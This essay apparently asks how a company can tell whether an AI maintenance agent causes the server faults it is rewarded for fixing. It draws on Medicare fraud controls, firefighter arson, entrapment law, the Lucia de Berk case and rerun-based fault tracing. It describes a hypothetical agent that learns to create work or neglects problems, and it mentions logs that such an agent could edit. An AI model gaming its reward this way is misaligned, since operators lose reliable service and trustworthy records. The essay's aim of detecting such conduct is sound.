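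In December 2014 Medicare began to require prior authorisation in three states, and in 2016 it added five more and Washington, DC. Companies had to show that a patient qualified before Medicare would pay for regular rides. Payments fell by 67.7% almost immediately and stayed down. Lawsuits reduced payments much less. After the first criminal case in a district, payments there fell by about 19% over two years, though this estimate is fairly uncertain, and civil cases had no detectable effect.

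Eliason and colleagues attribute the difference to how little a fraudulent company stood to lose in court. They estimate that only 2.4% of the companies that may have provided fraudulent rides faced a criminal case between 2007 and 2014, and 3.8% faced a civil one. The companies taken to court had received about $5.4 million each from Medicare, and many had spent the money by the time they lost. Given the low chance of a lawsuit and the amounts the government recovered, the expected financial cost of fraud was about $72,000. In the researchers' model, even the certainty of a civil suit would have deterred fraud less than prior authorisation did.

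The engineer could copy this by holding back the score for a repair until she has seen evidence of the fault. The agent would still fix the outage at once. She would need a record of the server's state just before the repair, but nothing from after it, so the check is compatible with myopic training.

Prior authorisation seems to have done patients little harm. The researchers could rule out a fall of 0.6% or more in the number of dialysis sessions, and they found no sign that health worsened among the patients who had relied on ambulances most. These are averages, though, and some patients may have had to find and pay for another way to travel. The paperwork cost a typical company at most about $3,500 over its lifetime. But the number of companies offering the rides fell by about a quarter, and companies for which dialysis rides were a small part of the business were the most likely to stop.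 Presumably some honest companies stopped because the forms weren't worth the trouble.

### Letters to doctors

A letter is much cheaper than an audit. In 2014 Medicare identified 1,518 doctors and other clinicians who prescribed, on average, about five times as many opioids and other high-risk drugs as their peers, and sent a randomly chosen half of them a letter telling them so. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) ruled out a reduction in prescribing of more than 1.4% over 90 days. The letter did not threaten an audit. About a fifth of the prescribers had already been the subject of a fraud or abuse investigation, so the letter may not have told them much.

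A second trial began in 2015 with the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give people with dementia to calm them. Half received three letters saying that their prescribing was unusually high and that Medicare was reviewing it. The others received a letter about an unrelated regulation. This time prescribing fell substantially and stayed lower for at least two years.

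*Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) then examined these doctors' patients with dementia. Quetiapine use fell by 6.7% among those in nursing homes and by 14.8% among those in the community. The researchers detected no harm to the patients' health and no switch to other antipsychotics. In nursing homes, the reduction had mostly disappeared after a year and a half.

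The trials can't show whether the mention of a review made the second set of letters work, because they also differed in the drug, the kind of prescriber, the number of letters and the length of the follow-up. Peer comparison also failed in *Strategies to Limit Benzodiazepine Use in Anesthesia for Older Adults*, a later trial covering 509,269 older adults.

Comparison with peers can fail for AI agents because the peers may be copies of the same agent. If a company runs twenty copies and they all neglect their disks, each looks normal beside the other nineteen.

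### Finding where a fire started

None of these checks covers the cause of the patient's illness. A nurse who had stopped a patient's heart would easily have passed a hospital audit, because the patient did need intensive care.

Fire departments have reason to check whether firefighters set the fires they respond to. The U.S. Fire Administration cites FBI research that found the telltale sign of a firefighter setting fires was a sudden rise in nuisance fires, such as burning rubbish, in the area one fire company reaches first. In 2003, no national fire or arson database recorded which fires firefighters had set, so departments tended to treat each case as isolated.

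South Carolina, which took firefighter arson more seriously than most states, offered awareness training to fire departments. Arrests of firefighters for arson fell from 47 in 1994 to 30 in 1995 and 3 in 1996, and officials called the programme a great success. The training came after a statewide teleconference in 1996, so it can't explain the drop in 1995. Fewer arrests also don't necessarily mean fewer fires.

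Fires often destroy the physical evidence of their origin. Once a fire reaches flashover, the point at which everything in the room is burning, the marks it leaves can mislead investigators. A passage quoted in CSIDDS's *AAAS, a very broad science group, looks at arson investigators* (2017) mentions a study in which 13 of 53 investigators correctly identified the quarter of the room where a fire had started, about as many as would have done so by guessing.

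What investigators are told before they examine a scene may also bias them. In *Folklore and Forensics*, Dehghani-Tafti and Bieber (2016) describe a fatal farmhouse fire in Minnesota in 2013 that left little to examine. The investigator arrived believing he knew where the fire had started, who had set it and why, and his testimony helped convict a man of arson. The same person often examines the scene and leads the search for a suspect. Dehghani-Tafti and Bieber recommend separating these jobs, keeping irrelevant information from the examiner, and having a second examiner look at the evidence without knowing the background of the case. Bieber estimated elsewhere that about two-thirds of overturned wrongful arson convictions involved unreliable methods that had made an accidental or unexplained fire look deliberate.

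An outage can also destroy evidence. When a disk fills up, the server may be unable to write to its log, so the log can end just before the most important events. The company therefore needs to keep a copy somewhere else, preferably where the agent can't edit it.

### Entrapment as a test of origin

Police officers earn credit for solving crimes and sometimes have the means to cause them. The entrapment defence in US federal law deals with one version of this problem. A defendant who shows that government agents induced the crime must go free unless prosecutors prove that he was already disposed to commit it.

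The leading case is *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a farmer in Nebraska, had ordered magazines with photographs of naked boys when that was legal. After the law changed, two government agencies spent 26 months writing to him, posing as invented organisations and a pen pal. Some letters urged him to oppose censorship. He finally ordered an illegal magazine, and a jury convicted him. Investigators who searched his house found no illegal material except what the government had sent.

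The Supreme Court overturned the conviction five to four, holding that prosecutors had to prove Jacobson was disposed to break this law before the government first approached him. His eventual order wasn't enough, because two years of letters might have created the disposition it revealed. The dissenting justices thought a jury could reasonably infer the disposition from how readily he ordered when someone finally offered him something to buy.

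Two features of this test are useful for checking an agent's repairs. First, it examines how things stood before the first contact, so the engineer would check what condition the server was in before the agent touched it. Second, it places the burden of proof on the party that gains from the arrest. The engineer could score a repair only if the record shows that the agent did not cause the fault, but honest agents would then lose points whenever the record was unclear.

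The defence frees the defendant but doesn't punish the officer, and it generally doesn't apply to private operators like the thief-takers. It also doesn't cover neglect, since an officer who watches a young thief become a serious criminal hasn't induced a crime.

### Counting who was there

When there is no physical evidence of how an emergency started, a hospital or fire department may look for people who are present at suspiciously many emergencies. This check would probably have drawn attention to a nurse such as Niels Högel, but it can also ruin innocent people's lives.

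In 2003 a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a hospital nurse in The Hague, of murdering patients and sentenced her to life in prison. An expert had calculated that the chance of her being on duty at so many deaths and resuscitations by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. An appeal court upheld her life sentence in 2004 and said it did not rely on this calculation, but the number had influenced the case from early on.

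The calculation treated all shifts as equally risky and all nurses as equally likely to encounter an incident. The hospital had also looked for suspicious incidents after her colleagues began to suspect her, so her presence affected which events counted as suspicious. The ward where the suspicion began had recorded slightly more deaths in the years before she arrived than over an equal period while she worked there. Medical experts later concluded that the deaths could have been natural, and a court acquitted her in 2010, after she had spent more than six years in prison.

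Even a correct calculation would have given only the probability of the coincidence if she was innocent. The court needed the probability that she was innocent given the coincidence, which can be very different when culprits are rare.

Suppose one person in a staff of 10,000 causes emergencies, and a statistical test always flags the culprit but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. The test will flag the culprit and about ten innocent people, so a flagged person has about a 1 in 11 chance of being guilty. The NVFC figure for firefighters arrested for arson implies a similar rate of culprits, so the same test applied to a million firefighters would flag about 100 culprits and 1,000 innocent people.

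A second test that was equally accurate and independent would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about one for every 100 culprits. But independence is hard to achieve. A nurse who works nights on a ward full of very sick patients will have a bad record this year and probably next year too, so counting again would mostly repeat the mistake. A laboratory test for a drug that nobody prescribed is better, because its errors don't depend on the rota. It also helps if the people who decide which incidents were suspicious don't know who was on duty.

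### Tracing a fault to an agent's earlier step

A company can investigate an AI agent much more thoroughly than a hospital can investigate a nurse, because it can record every command the agent runs. The record has to start well before the incident, because a faulty setting may have no effect for weeks. It should also include the state of the server, since neglecting a problem leaves no command in the record. Daily readings of free disk space would show that the disk had been filling since Monday while the agent did other things.

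A log shows what came before a fault but doesn't prove what caused it. To test whether a suspicious step was the cause, the engineer can restore a saved copy of the server from just before that step, leave the step out, and let everything else run as before. Because chance affects the result, she does many reruns with the step and many without it. Suppose the site goes down in 60 of 100 reruns with the agent's new setting and in 5 of 100 without it. If the setting never prevents an outage, it causes 55 of every 60 outages that occur when it is present, or about 92%.

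When the suspected fault is neglect, there is no step to leave out of the rerun, so the engineer has to add one, such as cleaning the disk on Tuesday, and see whether the site stays up. This test will often make the agent look guilty, because almost any outage could have been prevented by some earlier step. She still has to decide whether a decent agent would have cleaned the disk, given what it could see on Tuesday.

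Researchers already use reruns to study agents' mistakes, as He and colleagues did with their household agents. AgenTracer, a 2025 model that looks for the cause of failures in teams of AI agents, was trained partly on failed runs replayed with a step corrected and partly on successful runs with faults inserted.

Reading the log without rerunning anything takes less computation but is much less reliable. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues asked language models to read the records of failed runs by teams of agents and find the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy for finding the exact step was 14.2%. Newer models are probably better at this. However, the study covered only failed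 tasks, and an agent that breaks something and then repairs it may leave a record of success.

Reruns also can't show why the agent took the step, since a careless agent and one that has learned to create work may install the same faulty setting. To find out whether the reward is responsible, the company can train two versions of the agent that differ only in whether repairs earn points, then assign them to servers at random so that neither is systematically given the worst machines. Someone other than the agents has to count all the faults, including those the agents fix.

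This comparison needs a fair amount of data. Suppose servers run by the unrewarded version average two faults a month and those run by the rewarded version average three. If faults occur independently, the company needs to monitor about 40 servers in each group for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rewarded version averages only 2.2 faults, it needs more than 800 in each group. Real faults tend to come in clusters, which raises both numbers.

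This is quite feasible for a company with thousands of copies of an agent. The copies run the same model, so the company can pool their records, whereas a hospital has only one career's worth of shifts for each nurse. Wrongly suspecting an agent also does less harm. It may waste an engineer's afternoon, as long as she doesn't penalize the agent for it in training.

The main expense is storing copies of servers and rerunning them, perhaps 200 times for one incident. A rerun may also be inaccurate if the original outage depended on something outside the server, such as a sudden rush of customers. The engineer could save money by rerunning only a random sample of incidents and using the comparison between the two versions to choose the sample size.
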